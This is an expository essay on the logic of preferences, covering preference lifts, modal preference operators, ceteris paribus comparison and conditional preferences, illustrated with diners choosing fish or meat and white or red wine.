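Let p be fish, q pasta and r meat, and assume a complete ranking. If "fish or pasta" beats meat, the best dish isn't meat. If "fish or meat" beats pasta, the best dish isn't pasta. If both hold, the best dish is fish, so fish beats "pasta or meat". Together with Halpern's other axioms, this axiom implies transitivity. To get the logic of complete rankings, one adds the law von Wright was studying in 1972, that if p beats q, then any third option is worse than p or better than q.

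Chang checked which weak lifts remain reflexive and transitive when the ranking may have gaps. All-some, worst-case and Egli-Milner do. All-all isn't reflexive. For Diner A, meat isn't at least as good as meat, because meat-white isn't as good as meat-red. Each reflexive and transitive lift corresponds to a list of tests, and p is at least as good as q when p passes every test that q passes. All-some has one test for each outcome z, which p passes if it contains an outcome at least as good as z. Any lift of this form is reflexive and transitive because the relation "passes every test that the other passes" is.

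Some other lifts first remove the outcomes that two options share, much as von Wright's expansion does. This can destroy transitivity. Suppose a diner likes sole and trout equally and herring less, and the program applies weak all-some after removing shared outcomes. Then sole is at least as good as trout, and trout is at least as good as "sole or herring". Transitivity requires sole to be at least as good as "sole or herring", but removing sole from both options leaves nothing to compare with the herring, so the comparison fails. Chang also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary lift preserves reflexivity, or whether it preserves transitivity, so anyone who invents a new lift will have to prove these properties for it separately.

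### Who settles the rest

The right lift depends mostly on who decides the details that a sentence leaves open. Suppose Diner A has to order the wine first. If A also chooses the main course, white wine leads to fish-white and red to fish-red, so A should order white. All-some fits this case of *free choice*. If the kitchen chooses the main course, white could lead to meat-white, while the worst outcome with red is meat-red. If A wants to avoid the worst outcome, the worst-case lift is right and A should order red. Egli-Milner suits a program that doesn't know who will choose, because it gives a preference only when the best and worst cases agree.

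Under the all-all reading, preferring dishes without nuts to dishes with nuts means that every dish without nuts is better than every dish with them. This is true for someone with a serious nut allergy, and a program can act on it without knowing anything else about the menu, but few everyday preferences are this strict.

Using the all-some lift where the person can't choose the outcome is a particularly easy mistake. Under this lift, a preference still holds when outcomes are added to the preferred side. If a diner prefers sole to steak, then the diner also prefers "fish" to steak, even if the only other fish is day-old herring. Halpern rightly considers this property natural for likelihood, since adding possibilities can't make something less likely. It also suits a diner who reads the menu and picks the sole, but not one who has to eat whatever fish the kitchen sends out.

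If chance settles the details, neither extreme seems right. *A Logic for Preference Lifting Under Uncertainty and Its Decidability* (Fu and Zhao, 2023) proposes a lift that counts how many pairs of outcomes favour each side. For "fish over meat" the count is 4 to 0 for Diner A and 3 to 1 for Diner B. For "white over red" it is 2 to 2 for Diner A. Counting pairs uses more of the ranking than looking only at the best and worst cases, but preferences based on a simple majority of pairs can form a cycle. Suppose nine dishes, scored 1 to 9, are split into three menus with scores {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. The first menu beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine pairs. Expected utility avoids such cycles, but it needs numerical utilities, which people rarely supply.

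*Reasoning With Various Kinds of Preferences* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) distinguishes sixteen kinds of preference statement, from careful to opportunistic and from strict to loose, instead of picking a single lift. This is closer to how people talk, but somebody still has to decide which of the sixteen kinds a given sentence expresses.

The same person may even switch lifts. Chang uses a well-known problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain programme when they read about survivors and the gamble when they read about deaths. On Chang's account, they rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, with 600 survivors first, then 200, then none. Reading about survivors leads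 them to compare the worst cases, where 200 beats none, and reading about deaths leads them to compare the best cases, where 600 beats 200.

Chang proves that such a switch can't be redescribed as a change in the ranking. A best-case comparison would favour the certain programme only if the person ranked 200 survivors above 600. They would then also choose 200 survivors over 600 in a straight choice, and nobody does that. The account leaves out the probabilities, so it would predict the same switch if the gamble had a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is hard to believe. Still, when a program receives two conflicting answers from the same person, it should compare the wording of the questions before it rewrites the ranking, because the person may not have changed their mind about any outcome.

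### A modal language for preferences

To reason with lifted preferences, a program needs a formal language for them. The 2009 paper by van Benthem and colleagues adds three operators to ordinary propositional logic. The program evaluates each formula at a particular outcome:

- ◇≽φ means that φ is true in some outcome at least as good as this one.
- ◇≻φ means that φ is true in some outcome strictly better than this one.
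- Eφ means that φ is true in some outcome, however good or bad.

For Diner A at fish-red, "◇≻ white" is true, because fish-white is better, and "◇≽ meat" is false, because both meat dinners are worse. The abbreviation □≽φ means that φ is true in *every* outcome at least as good as this one, and the abbreviation Uφ means that φ is true in every outcome.

With p as the preferred option, two of the lifts become short formulas:

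- Some-some: E(q ∧ ◇≻p). Somewhere there is a q-outcome with a better p-outcome.
- All-some: U(q → ◇≻p). Every q-outcome has a better p-outcome.

To check "white over red" for Diner A, the program visits fish-red and meat-red and finds fish-white above each, so U(red → ◇≻ white) is true. To check "red over white", it visits fish-white and stops, because nothing is above fish-white and the statement is therefore false.

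Sources differ on which side of these formulas holds the better option, so readers who take them from the literature need to check. Van Benthem and colleagues put the better option on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic uses both conventions. It first defines all-some so that p ≥ q requires, for every q-outcome, a p-outcome at least as good, which puts the better option on the left. It later defines φ ≥ ψ as U(φ → ◇≽ψ), which puts the better option on the right. A programmer who read the second formula using the first convention would conclude that Diner A prefers red wine to white.

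The main axioms are as follows.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| φ → ◇≽φ | Every outcome is at least as good as itself. |
| ◇≽◇≽φ → ◇≽φ | "At least as good" is transitive. |
| ◇≻φ → ◇≽φ | A better outcome is at least as good. |
| ◇≻◇≽φ → ◇≻φ and ◇≽◇≻φ → ◇≻φ | Two steps up, one of them strict, make a strict step up. |
| φ ∧ ◇≽ψ → ◇≻ψ ∨ ◇≽(ψ ∧ ◇≽φ) | If another outcome is at least as good as this one, it is either strictly better or a tie. |
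| ◇≽φ → Eφ | Whatever is true in an outcome at least as good is true somewhere. |

With the standard rules for "somewhere" and "everywhere", these axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all rankings, including those with gaps, has a proof. The properties of a lift then become theorems. For example, weak all-some is transitive. Suppose U(q → ◇≽p) and U(r → ◇≽q). For every r-outcome, some q-outcome is at least as good, and for that q-outcome, some p-outcome is at least as good. So ◇≽◇≽p holds at every r-outcome. The second axiom reduces this to ◇≽p, which gives U(r → ◇≽p).

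The 2005 paper by van Benthem and colleagues lists further laws of this lift, along with one that fails. If two options are each preferred to a third, having both isn't necessarily preferred to it. For example, Diner A prefers fish to meat-white and, because of meat-red, prefers meat to meat-white, but no dinner on the menu is both fish and meat.

Both papers credit the main idea to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, later a co-author of the CP-nets paper. Boutilier's work of the early 1990s had already defined comparisons between propositions using two operators, one for the ranking and one for "everywhere", but it assumed a complete ranking. Boutilier's *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* uses a logic of this kind to represent both what people prefer and what is normally the case. The same operators can also define "if ... then" statements and preferences that hold other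 things equal.

### Why all-all needs a complete ranking

The all-all formula in this language is U(p → □≽¬q), which is true when no q-outcome is at least as good as any p-outcome. If the ranking is complete, an outcome that isn't at least as good as another must be worse, so the formula has its intended meaning that every p-outcome is better than every q-outcome. This no longer follows if some outcomes can't be compared. Suppose a menu offers only fish-red and meat-red, and the diner can't compare them. The meat dinner is not at least as good as the fish dinner, so the formula is true and the program reports a preference for fish. By the same reasoning, it also reports a preference for meat.

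No formula built from these operators can define all-all. Van Benthem and colleagues prove this with two small models, which we can picture as restaurants. The first model has one restaurant with one fish dinner and one meat dinner, and the fish is better. The second has two such restaurants, and the diner can't compare a dinner at one with a dinner at the other. Every fish dinner is better than every meat dinner in the first model but not in the second, where the fish at one restaurant isn't better than the meat at the other. In both models, though, the only dinner at least as good as a fish dinner is that dinner itself, and each meat dinner has exactly one fish dinner above it. "Somewhere" and "everywhere" don't separate the models either, because both contain the same kinds of dinner. Matching fish with fish and meat with meat is therefore what logicians call a *bisimulation*. Every formula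 has the same truth value at matching dinners, so none can be true throughout the first model and false in the second, as a definition of all-all would have to be.

The simplest way around this is to assume a complete ranking, as the 2009 paper does when it defines von Wright's notion of preference. That is a strong assumption about people, for the reasons given earlier. The other option is to use a richer language. The 2005 paper points out that first-order logic with two variables can define all-all and is still decidable. Chang's language adds names and variables for outcomes and can express every lift that first-order logic can define. This includes all five lifts in the table but not the ones based on counting.

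### Three grades of outcome

All-all has a worse problem that appears even with a complete ranking. Doyle and Wellman call it the "no comparatives" theorem and illustrate it with a choice of job. Suppose a person says that high pay is better than low pay and that short hours are better than long hours. Under the weak all-all reading, every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one, and every short-hours job is at least as good as every long-hours one. A high-paying job with long hours is then at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours by the first statement, and at most as good by the second. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, although the person has said nothing about how to trade pay against hours.

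If the person later adds that they would take the high-paying job with long hours, the program has a contradiction. If the program interprets the original statements as strict all-all preferences, they already contradict each other, because each job must be better than the other.

Adding a third goal, a short commute, gives a stranger result. Suppose jobs A and B both have high pay and a long commute, but A has long hours and B has short hours. B is at least as good as A because of its hours, and most people would call it better. Now suppose there is also a job C with low pay and a short commute. A is at least as good as C because of its pay, and C is at least as good as B because of its commute. By transitivity, A is at least as good as B, so the two tie and B's shorter hours make no difference.

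The general proof works the same way. Suppose each of several goals is at least as good as its negation in the all-all sense, and for any two goals there is an outcome that meets the first without the second. An outcome that meets every goal is at least as good as any that misses one, and an outcome that meets at least one goal is at least as good as any that meets none. Now take two outcomes x and y that each meet some goals and miss others. If x meets a goal that y misses, x is at least as good as y. If it doesn't, pick a goal p that x meets and a goal q that y misses. Then y also meets p, and x also misses q. Some outcome z meets q without p, so x is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as y. Therefore x is at least as good as y. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that y is at least as good as x, so they tie.

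At most three grades remain: outcomes that meet every goal, outcomes that meet none, and everything in between. With twenty yes/no goals that can be met in any combination, 1,048,574 of the 1,048,576 outcomes are tied in the middle grade, and adding more such goals increases the number tied.

The weaker lifts avoid the forced ties but leave much of the ranking undetermined. Under all-some, the statements about pay and hours imply only that the best job has high pay and short hours, which doesn't help if that job is unavailable. Under Egli-Milner, they also imply that the worst job has low pay and long hours, but they leave the ranking of the two middle jobs open. With the commute as a third goal, only the best and worst of the eight possible jobs have a fixed place. The program still can't infer that shorter hours improve a job when pay and commute stay the same.

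That last inference is probably what the person had in mind from the start. Doyle and Wellman conclude that "high pay rather than low pay" should compare only jobs that are otherwise the same, not every high-paying job with every low-paying one.

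## Saying what "other things being equal" means

The phrase "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*, limits a comparison to outcomes that match in every other relevant respect. People also use it to mean "in normal circumstances", but that is a separate idea with its own logic.

Von Wright built the equality reading into his system of 1963 with the law of *amplification*:

p ≻ q ↔ ((p ∧ r) ≻ (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) ≻ (q ∧ ¬r))

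Here r is any variable that occurs in neither p nor q. By this law, preferring p to q is the same as preferring p to q both when r is true and when r is false.

His example is a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. This person may still choose an umbrella and boots over a raincoat and no boots, because dry feet matter more than either. The full ranking might be:

raincoat with boots ≻ umbrella with boots ≻ raincoat without boots ≻ umbrella without boots

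"Raincoat over umbrella" is false in the all-all sense, because one umbrella outcome is preferred to one raincoat outcome. Amplification, with r as "I have my boots", requires only two comparisons, one where both outcomes include boots and one where neither does. The raincoat is preferred in both, so the statement is true under amplification.

### Why r must be a new variable

Logicians normally allow *substitution*, which means replacing a variable in a law with any formula, provided they replace it everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that amplification can't be combined with this rule. If we replace r with "it is raining or it isn't", which is always true, then ¬r is impossible, and so are p ∧ ¬r and q ∧ ¬r. By the last part of the law, anyone who prefers p to q must then also prefer the impossible to the impossible. This violates asymmetry, so no one could have any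 preferences.

A more ordinary substitution also goes wrong. If r is "fish", then "fish over meat" implies that the diner prefers a dinner that is both fish and not fish to a meat dinner.

The restriction on r prevents these results, but it makes the law depend on which variables the programmer chose. Doyle and Wellman criticise von Wright for treating "all else" as a matter of syntax in this way, and say his logic supports only the simplest inferences.

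### Comparing within a class

Doyle and Wellman's definition works with the outcomes themselves. To test whether p is preferred to q, a program takes four steps:

1. Divide the outcomes into classes, so that two outcomes are in the same class exactly when they are the same, other things being equal.
2. In each class, find the outcomes where p is true and q is false, and those where q is true and p is false.
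3. Count p as at least as good as q if, within every class, each outcome of the p-only kind is at least as good as each outcome of the q-only kind.
4. Count p as strictly preferred if p is at least as good as q but q isn't at least as good as p.

The classes may change with the comparison. When comparing fish with meat, two dinners are in the same class if they have the same wine. When comparing white wine with red, they are in the same class if they have the same main course. Doyle and Wellman call the rule that assigns a division into classes to each comparison a *contextual equivalence*.

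For "fish over meat", the menu has two classes.

| Class | Diner A | Diner B |
|---|---|---|
| White wine | fish-white ≻ meat-white | fish-white ≻ meat-white |
| Red wine | fish-red ≻ meat-red | meat-red ≻ fish-red |

Diner A therefore prefers fish to meat, ceteris paribus. Diner B doesn't, because B wants meat when the wine is red. B doesn't prefer meat to fish ceteris paribus either, because that preference fails in the white-wine class.

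Diner B can still sincerely say "I prefer fish to meat" and mean "if I can also choose the wine", which is the all-some lift. A program can tell the two meanings apart by asking what B would order if only red wine were available.

Six of the 24 possible rankings make "fish over meat" true ceteris paribus. They include all four that satisfy the all-all lift, and they are among the eight that satisfy Egli-Milner. One of the two that fail the all-all lift is, from best to worst, fish-white, meat-white, fish-red, meat-red. Someone with this ranking prefers white wine and cares more about the colour of the wine than about the food, but always prefers fish when the wine is the same.

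The definition also removes the forced ties among jobs. The goals of high pay, short hours and a short commute give 12 direct comparisons between the eight possible jobs, four for each goal. Transitivity between single jobs extends these to 19 of the 28 pairs. The other nine pairs remain undecided, such as a well-paid job with long hours and a badly paid job with short hours and the same commute. The person can settle any of these pairs later without contradicting the original goals.

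Under step 4, a strict preference requires a strict improvement in only one class. A diner who prefers fish when the wine is white and is indifferent when it is red still counts as preferring fish.

### Writing the list into the formula

Van Benthem and colleagues include the things held fixed in the formula itself. In their language, Γ (gamma) is a set of formulas, and two outcomes agree on Γ if the same members of Γ are true in both. Each operator from the basic language then has a version that covers only the outcomes that agree with the present one on Γ. These versions are ⟨Γ⟩≽ for ◇≽ ("at least as good"), ⟨Γ⟩≻ for ◇≻ ("strictly better") and ⟨Γ⟩ for E ("somewhere"). For example, ⟨Γ⟩≽φ means that φ is true in some outcome that is at least as good as this one and agrees with it on Γ. If Γ is empty, all outcomes agree, and these are the old operators. Square brackets change "some" to "every".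 With the preferred option on the left, von Wright's notion of preference becomes:

U(p → [Γ]≽¬q)

This is true when no q-outcome is at least as good as a p-outcome that agrees with it on Γ. It is equivalent to the all-all lift inside each class, so it has its intended meaning only if the ranking is complete. It is stricter than Doyle and Wellman's definition because it requires a strict improvement in every class that contains both options.

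To test "fish over meat" for Diner B, let Γ contain only "white". At fish-red, the outcomes that are at least as good are fish-white, meat-red and fish-red itself. Fish-white doesn't count because it has a different wine, but meat-red does, so the formula is false. For Diner A, no meat dinner is at least as good as any fish dinner, so the formula is true.

The new axioms describe how the list works.

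| Axiom | When it applies | In words |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨Γ⟩φ → φ and ⟨Γ⟩¬φ → ¬φ | φ is in Γ | A fixed formula has the same truth value in all outcomes that agree. |
| ⟨Γ′⟩φ → ⟨Γ⟩φ | Γ′ contains all of Γ | Outcomes that agree on a longer list also agree on a shorter one. |
| φ ∧ ⟨Γ⟩(α ∧ φ) → ⟨Γ ∪ {φ}⟩α | always, and also with ¬φ in place of φ | If φ is true both here and in an agreeing α-outcome, φ can join the list. |

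The last two also have versions for ⟨Γ⟩≽ and ⟨Γ⟩≻. Together with restricted versions of the basic axioms, they are complete if Γ is finite. Amplification becomes a theorem when Γ contains every variable that doesn't appear in p or q, because outcomes are then compared only if they agree on any such variable r.

Computers can check this kind of reasoning. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) encodes the operators in a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs. The program automatically proved the axioms for fixed formulas.

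The operators can also define a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose the two diners share one dinner, with B choosing the main course and A the wine. In the formulas below, ⊤ is a formula that is always true, and the subscript shows whose ranking applies. A dinner is an equilibrium if both of these are true there:

- ¬⟨{fish}⟩≻ᴬ ⊤: with the main course fixed, nothing is better for A.
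- ¬⟨{white}⟩≻ᴮ ⊤: with the wine fixed, nothing is better for B.

Fish-white satisfies both, but so does meat-red. Both diners prefer fish-white to meat-red, yet neither can get there alone.

### Short lists, long lists and infinite lists

A finite Γ adds convenience but no expressive power, because the basic language can go through the cases one by one. If Γ contains only "white", then ⟨Γ⟩≽ meat is equivalent to:

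(white ∧ ◇≽(white ∧ meat)) ∨ (¬white ∧ ◇≽(¬white ∧ meat))

Either the wine here is white and some dinner at least as good has meat and white wine, or the wine here isn't white and some dinner at least as good has meat but no white wine. If the list also includes a starter and a window table, there are eight cases, one for each way the three conditions can be true or false. With n conditions there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so twenty conditions can give more than a million.

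Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, studied the computational complexity of the part of this logic that leaves out preference and allows only variables in Γ. When operators are nested, the simple translation multiplies the cases at each level. They avoid this by giving each subformula a new name, which keeps the growth to a single exponential. A program can therefore always decide whether a formula is satisfiable, although the guaranteed upper bound on the time is still very high. If the lists have a fixed maximum size, the problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic. Modern solvers often handle such problems well, so it is worth some effort to keep the lists short.

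Von Wright's rule tends to produce long lists, because it fixes everything the speaker doesn't mention. Seligman and Girard point out in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* that most laws let only a few things vary, so Γ is typically infinite. If a menu has finitely many outcomes, some finite list always produces the same classes as an infinite one. In general, though, an infinite list can express things the basic language can't.

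For example, for every number n, let Γ contain a formula that is true at an outcome when one can climb n steps from it, each to a better outcome. Suppose some outcome t is better than the present outcome s and agrees with it on Γ. One can climb one step from s to t, so by agreement one can also climb one step from t. That makes two steps from s, so there must be two from t, and so on. A climb never returns to an earlier outcome, so there must be infinitely many outcomes. A program that looks for a model containing such an s and t by trying larger and larger finite models will never find one.

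Seligman and Girard axiomatised part of the infinite logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's July 2025 entry describes the axiomatisation for arbitrary infinite sets as still open.

### Who chooses what to hold fixed

*Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) describes a person who prefers fish to beef but is beaten with a mallet whenever they eat fish. This person might take back "I prefer fish to beef" and still maintain "I prefer fish to beef, ceteris paribus". The second statement makes sense only if the beating is among the things held fixed, and the logic doesn't determine what those things are.

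A longer list makes a preference easier to satisfy, because fewer pairs of outcomes agree on every item on it. The table shows four possible lists for the same four dinners. "Suitable" means that the wine suits the food, as in fish with white wine and meat with red.

| Held fixed | Classes | A: fish over meat | B: fish over meat | Either: meat over fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four dinners together | yes | no | no |
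| Colour of the wine | fish-white with meat-white; fish-red with meat-red | yes | no | no |
| Whether the wine is suitable | fish-white with meat-red; fish-red with meat-white | yes | yes | no |
| Both | each dinner alone | yes | yes | yes |

The test is the all-all lift when nothing is held fixed. If the two features being compared are themselves held fixed, no pair of outcomes is left to compare, so every preference is true and so is its opposite. Before accepting a ceteris paribus statement, a program should therefore check that at least one pair of outcomes differs in the compared features and agrees on everything held fixed.

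Fixing suitability instead of colour reverses the answer for Diner B, although B's ranking hasn't changed. Von Wright's rule fixes whichever of the two the programmer used, along with main course, to describe the dinners, even though both descriptions identify the same four dinners. Doyle and Wellman's definition doesn't depend on the variables, but someone still has to supply the classes.

The best guide is probably what would stay the same if the person switched. If the restaurant has already opened a bottle of red, the colour will stay the same, and B should have meat. If the waiter always brings a wine to suit the food, the suitability will stay the same, and B should have fish.

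### Features that can't vary separately

The person with the mallet also raises a harder problem. If a beating follows every fish dinner and no beef dinner, any two outcomes that differ in food also differ in whether there is a beating. "Fish over beef" and "beef over fish" are then both true, but only because there are no outcomes to compare. The speaker presumably has in mind a fish dinner without a beating, which is not one of the possible outcomes.

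Doyle and Wellman give an example with five body types: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Suppose taller is better at a given weight and thinner is better at a given height. These preferences partly rank the first four types, but they imply nothing about short, fat people, because no other type shares their height or weight. Doyle and Wellman suggest adding enough individuals, "real or fictitious", to connect the existing ones. If the program includes an imaginary short, trim person, then tall and trim is at least as good as short and trim, which is at least as good as short and fat.

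However, imaginary outcomes can become very strange, because making them match reality exactly in one respect forces large differences in others. Girard and Triplett quote the philosopher David Lewis on the sentence "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". If we keep the kangaroos' tracks in the sand as they are, something other than a tail must have made the tail marks. If we keep their genes as they are, genes must work differently.

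Even Hansson's example of living-room tables has this problem. A round table as wide as a square one has about a fifth less surface area, and one with the same area is about 13 percent wider. Nobody can hold both width and area fixed when comparing the two shapes, so a shop that recommends tables has to know whether the customer has limited floor space or needs more room on the table.

Girard and Triplett propose two ways to relax the requirement that everything on the list stays the same. The first keeps as many items as possible the same. The second counts one outcome as closer than another only if it keeps everything the other keeps and something more. They developed both for statements about what would have happened, and tested them on "if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust".

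The philosopher Kit Fine used this sentence against Lewis's theory, which evaluates it in the world most similar to ours where Nixon presses the button. Fine argued that a world where a small miracle stops the missile is more similar to ours than one destroyed by nuclear war, so the theory makes the sentence false. Girard and Triplett reply by holding the absence of a miracle fixed. This excludes Fine's world and makes the sentence true on the strict reading and both relaxed ones.

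Von Wright's rule would also hold fixed that no missile is launched. In Fine's story, no world where Nixon presses the button satisfies both conditions, so on the strict reading the sentence and its opposite are both true. If the program counts the items each world keeps, the miracle world and the war world tie at one each, and the miracle world wins on the original order of similarity. If the program requires one world to keep everything the other does and more, it can't compare them, and neither the sentence nor its opposite is true. Relaxing the requirement removes the empty comparisons, but the answer still depends on a sensible choice of list. Girard and Triplett leave the launch off it, because whether the missile launches must be free to vary.

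### Chains that break

Missing outcomes can also make ceteris paribus preferences intransitive. Suppose a diner prefers a starter to a dessert and a dessert to cheese, and the kitchen serves every combination of the three. Under Doyle and Wellman's definition, with the unmentioned item fixed, the two statements imply:

- starter only ≻ dessert only ≻ cheese only
- starter and dessert ≻ starter and cheese ≻ dessert and cheese

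It follows that the diner prefers a starter to cheese, with or without dessert. Now suppose the kitchen stops serving dessert on its own. The two original statements no longer link "starter only" to "cheese only", so the diner may prefer the cheese. If so, both statements are still true, but "starter over cheese" is false.

In this example the item held fixed changes from one statement to the next, and Van Benthem and colleagues observe that transitivity can fail when this happens. They also write that transitivity holds when the list of items held fixed stays the same and the middle option is possible, but this condition is too weak. The middle option must be possible in every class that contains the other two. Suppose a restaurant serves pasta only on Mondays, and fish and meat only on other days. With the day fixed, "fish over pasta" and "pasta over meat" are both true because pasta is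 never served on the same day as fish or meat. They imply nothing about whether the diner prefers fish to meat on Tuesday.

Doyle and Wellman's definition has a similar weakness, because every option ties with an impossible one. Meat-white is at least as good as an impossible dinner, which is at least as good as fish-white, but no diner in the example would consider meat-white and fish-white equally good. For the same reason, "tea with cake" ties with "tea", however much the speaker likes cake.

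Adding detail to a statement can also make it false. The lover of white wine from earlier, who ranks the dinners fish-white, meat-white, fish-red, meat-red, prefers fish to meat when the wine is the same. But it is false under von Wright's rule that this diner prefers fish to the meat-white dinner. That statement mentions wine, so the rule no longer holds the wine fixed. The program must now compare fish-red with meat-white, and the diner prefers meat-white.

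A program also can't safely split a goal into parts. Diner B prefers fish with white wine to every other dinner, but doesn't prefer fish to meat or white to red, other things being equal. If the fish ran out, a planner that had recorded "fish" and "white wine" as separate goals would still pursue the white wine and serve it with meat, which is B's worst dinner. Planners commonly split goals this way, but Doyle and Wellman warn that it isn't always valid.

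A program can avoid the broken chains, as CP-nets do, by turning each statement into comparisons between single outcomes and applying transitivity only to those comparisons.

### Comparing the nearest outcomes

In *Deontic modality based on preference*, Osherson and Weinstein (2014) compare just two outcomes at a time. In their account, a person considering p and q imagines one situation in which p is true and another in which q is true, each otherwise as much like the present one as possible, and then compares the two.

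Formally, a *selection function* s chooses one p-outcome, s(w, p), for each outcome w and each possible proposition p. A utility function u gives every outcome a number. Then p ≽ q is true at w exactly when u(s(w, p)) ≥ u(s(w, q)). (Osherson and Weinstein elsewhere use several utility scales, one for each kind of reason.)

The answer can therefore depend on the present situation. If Diner B currently has white wine, the nearest fish and meat dinners are fish-white and meat-white, so B prefers fish. If B has red wine, they are fish-red and meat-red, so B prefers meat. Diner A prefers fish in both cases. If the features are main course and wine colour, "fish over meat" is true ceteris paribus exactly when it is true in this sense at all four dinners.

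Osherson and Weinstein measure nearness by which features change. A p-outcome can't be selected if another p-outcome changes only some of the same features. For example, someone with neither a starter nor a dessert who imagines having "a starter or a dessert" will imagine having only one of them. To settle which one, a more detailed version gives each feature a weight and selects the p-outcome whose changed features have the lowest total weight. If the starter has weight 3 and the dessert weight 1, the person imagines adding the dessert.

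This approach avoids several of the problems above. Preferences are transitive at any given outcome, because each proposition has a single representative there and the program only compares numbers. Impossible options don't tie with everything, because any comparison that involves one is false. The program can also compare options when their features are linked. For the person with the mallet, the nearest possible fish dinner includes the beating, so the program will recommend beef.

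However, the approach requires a utility for every outcome and compares every pair of options, even when the person can't. Like von Wright's rule, it also depends on the choice of features. If the programmer describes dinners by main course and suitability, the fish dinner nearest to meat-red is fish-white rather than fish-red, and Diner B now prefers fish. The approach seems best for changing an order already placed. For a standing preference that has to apply on other nights, a program needs an answer that doesn't depend on the current meal.

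Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) offers a general way to derive preferences between states of affairs from preferences between complete alternatives, and treats ceteris paribus preference as one instance. It replaces possible worlds with alternatives that are complete only for the context. Alternatives for a living-room table might specify its shape, height, wood, finish and price, but not the weather. This keeps "everything else" down to a manageable list, but the designer has to decide what the alternatives include, such as whether to describe the wine on the dinner menu by its colour or by whether it suits the food.

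## Adding conditions and exceptions

Both diners prefer white wine to red with fish and red to white with meat. So when we compare meals with the same main course, neither "white over red" nor "red over white" holds for both fish and meat. Either diner would give a waiter a conditional preference, such as "If I'm having fish, I'd like white rather than red." A programmer who turns this sentence into a formula has to decide where to put the "if".

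### Three places for the "if"

The obvious choice is the *material conditional*, the "if ... then" of ordinary logic. The formula fish → white is false only of a fish dinner without white wine. On this menu, that means it is false of fish-red and true of the other three dinners. The programmer might then record that the diner prefers the conditional to be true:

(fish → white) ≻ ¬(fish → white)

Under the all-all lift, every dinner that makes the conditional true must be preferred to every dinner that makes it false. Meat-white makes it true because it contains no fish, but Diner A ranks meat-white last, below fish-red, so the formula is false of A. It is false of B for the same reason. The formula is true only of a diner who ranks fish-red last, and neither diner does.

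A weaker lift makes the formula too easy to satisfy. Under all-some, it requires only that some other dinner be better than fish-red. This is true of both diners, but also of someone who ranks meat-red first, fish-red second and fish-white third, and so prefers red wine with fish.

Moving the arrow outside the preference, as in fish → (white ≻ red), doesn't help either. A lifted preference compares whole sets of outcomes, so it has the same truth value at every dinner. The new formula is automatically true at a meat dinner, and at a fish dinner it requires white to be preferred to red across all dinners, including those with meat.

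A better solution is to restrict the comparison to fish dinners:

(fish ∧ white) ≻ (fish ∧ red)

With four dinners, each side contains a single outcome, so every lift gives fish-white ≻ fish-red. Both diners have this preference, and the meat dinners no longer affect the comparison. On a longer menu, the choice of lift matters again. Under all-all, a burnt sole with white wine would have to be preferred to a perfect turbot with red. Comparing only dinners that match in every other feature avoids this, and the tables in a CP-net store conditional preferences of that kind.

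The third option is to say that the best fish dinners have white wine. Logicians write this as fish ⇒ white, where A ⇒ B means B is true in all the best A-outcomes. Bengt Hansson used this idea in 1969 to interpret conditional obligations ("if A, it ought to be that B"). David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals has a similar structure, but it uses the outcomes closest to the actual one instead of the best ones.

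| Formalisation | What it requires on this menu | Diner A | Diner B | Rankings left, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional, all-all | fish-red is the worst dinner | no | no | 6 |
| Comparison restricted to fish | fish-white ≻ fish-red | yes | yes | 12 |
| Best fish dinners have white | fish-white ≻ fish-red | yes | yes | 12 |

The last two rows agree only because the menu is small. Suppose the kitchen adds rosé, and with fish the diner likes rosé best, then white, then red. "White over red, if fish" is still true, but the best fish dinners now have rosé.

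The conditional can also be true when the restricted comparison is false. Suppose a diner always prefers having a starter, and wants white wine with fish after a starter but red without one. The best fish dinner has a starter and white wine, so fish ⇒ white is true. If the kitchen runs out of starters, a program that relies on this conditional will choose white, which is the wrong wine. The restricted comparison, which holds the starter fixed, is false because the diner prefers red without a starter, so it wouldn't have misled the program.

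### Turning preferences into conditionals and back

Preferences and conditionals of the "best outcomes" kind can define each other. With a complete ranking and a finite menu, the translations are:

- p ≻ q, under all-some, becomes (p ∨ q) ⇒ (p ∧ ¬q): the best outcomes with p or q have p and not q.
- A ⇒ B becomes (A ∧ B) ≻ (A ∧ ¬B), under all-some: the best A-outcome with B beats the best A-outcome without B.

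The translations need at least one possible outcome on the "if" side, since a conditional with an impossible condition is automatically true. On a menu with only two wines, fish ⇒ white is therefore the same statement as the restricted comparison under all-some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the strict preference in words, but the formula beside it defines the weak one.

The encyclopedia illustrates the connection with a person who prefers fish to meat and meat to vegetarian food. In a steakhouse that offers only steak or salad, this person prefers steak. Translated into a conditional, "meat over vegetarian" means that among the outcomes with meat or vegetarian food, the best ones have meat. The steakhouse offers one dish of each kind, so steak seems to be the better choice under this conditional. The preference for fish doesn't affect the choice because fish isn't on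 the menu.

One step in this reasoning can fail. "Meat over vegetarian", read as all-some, compares the best meat dish with the best vegetarian dish anywhere. Suppose the person loves roast lamb but would rather eat salad than steak. The general preference is then true, but recommending meat is wrong if the menu has only steak and salad. The step is safe if at least one of the best dishes from the wider set is still available, because those that remain are then the best dishes on the shorter menu. If none remain, the program has to look further down the ranking, where the conditional gives no information.

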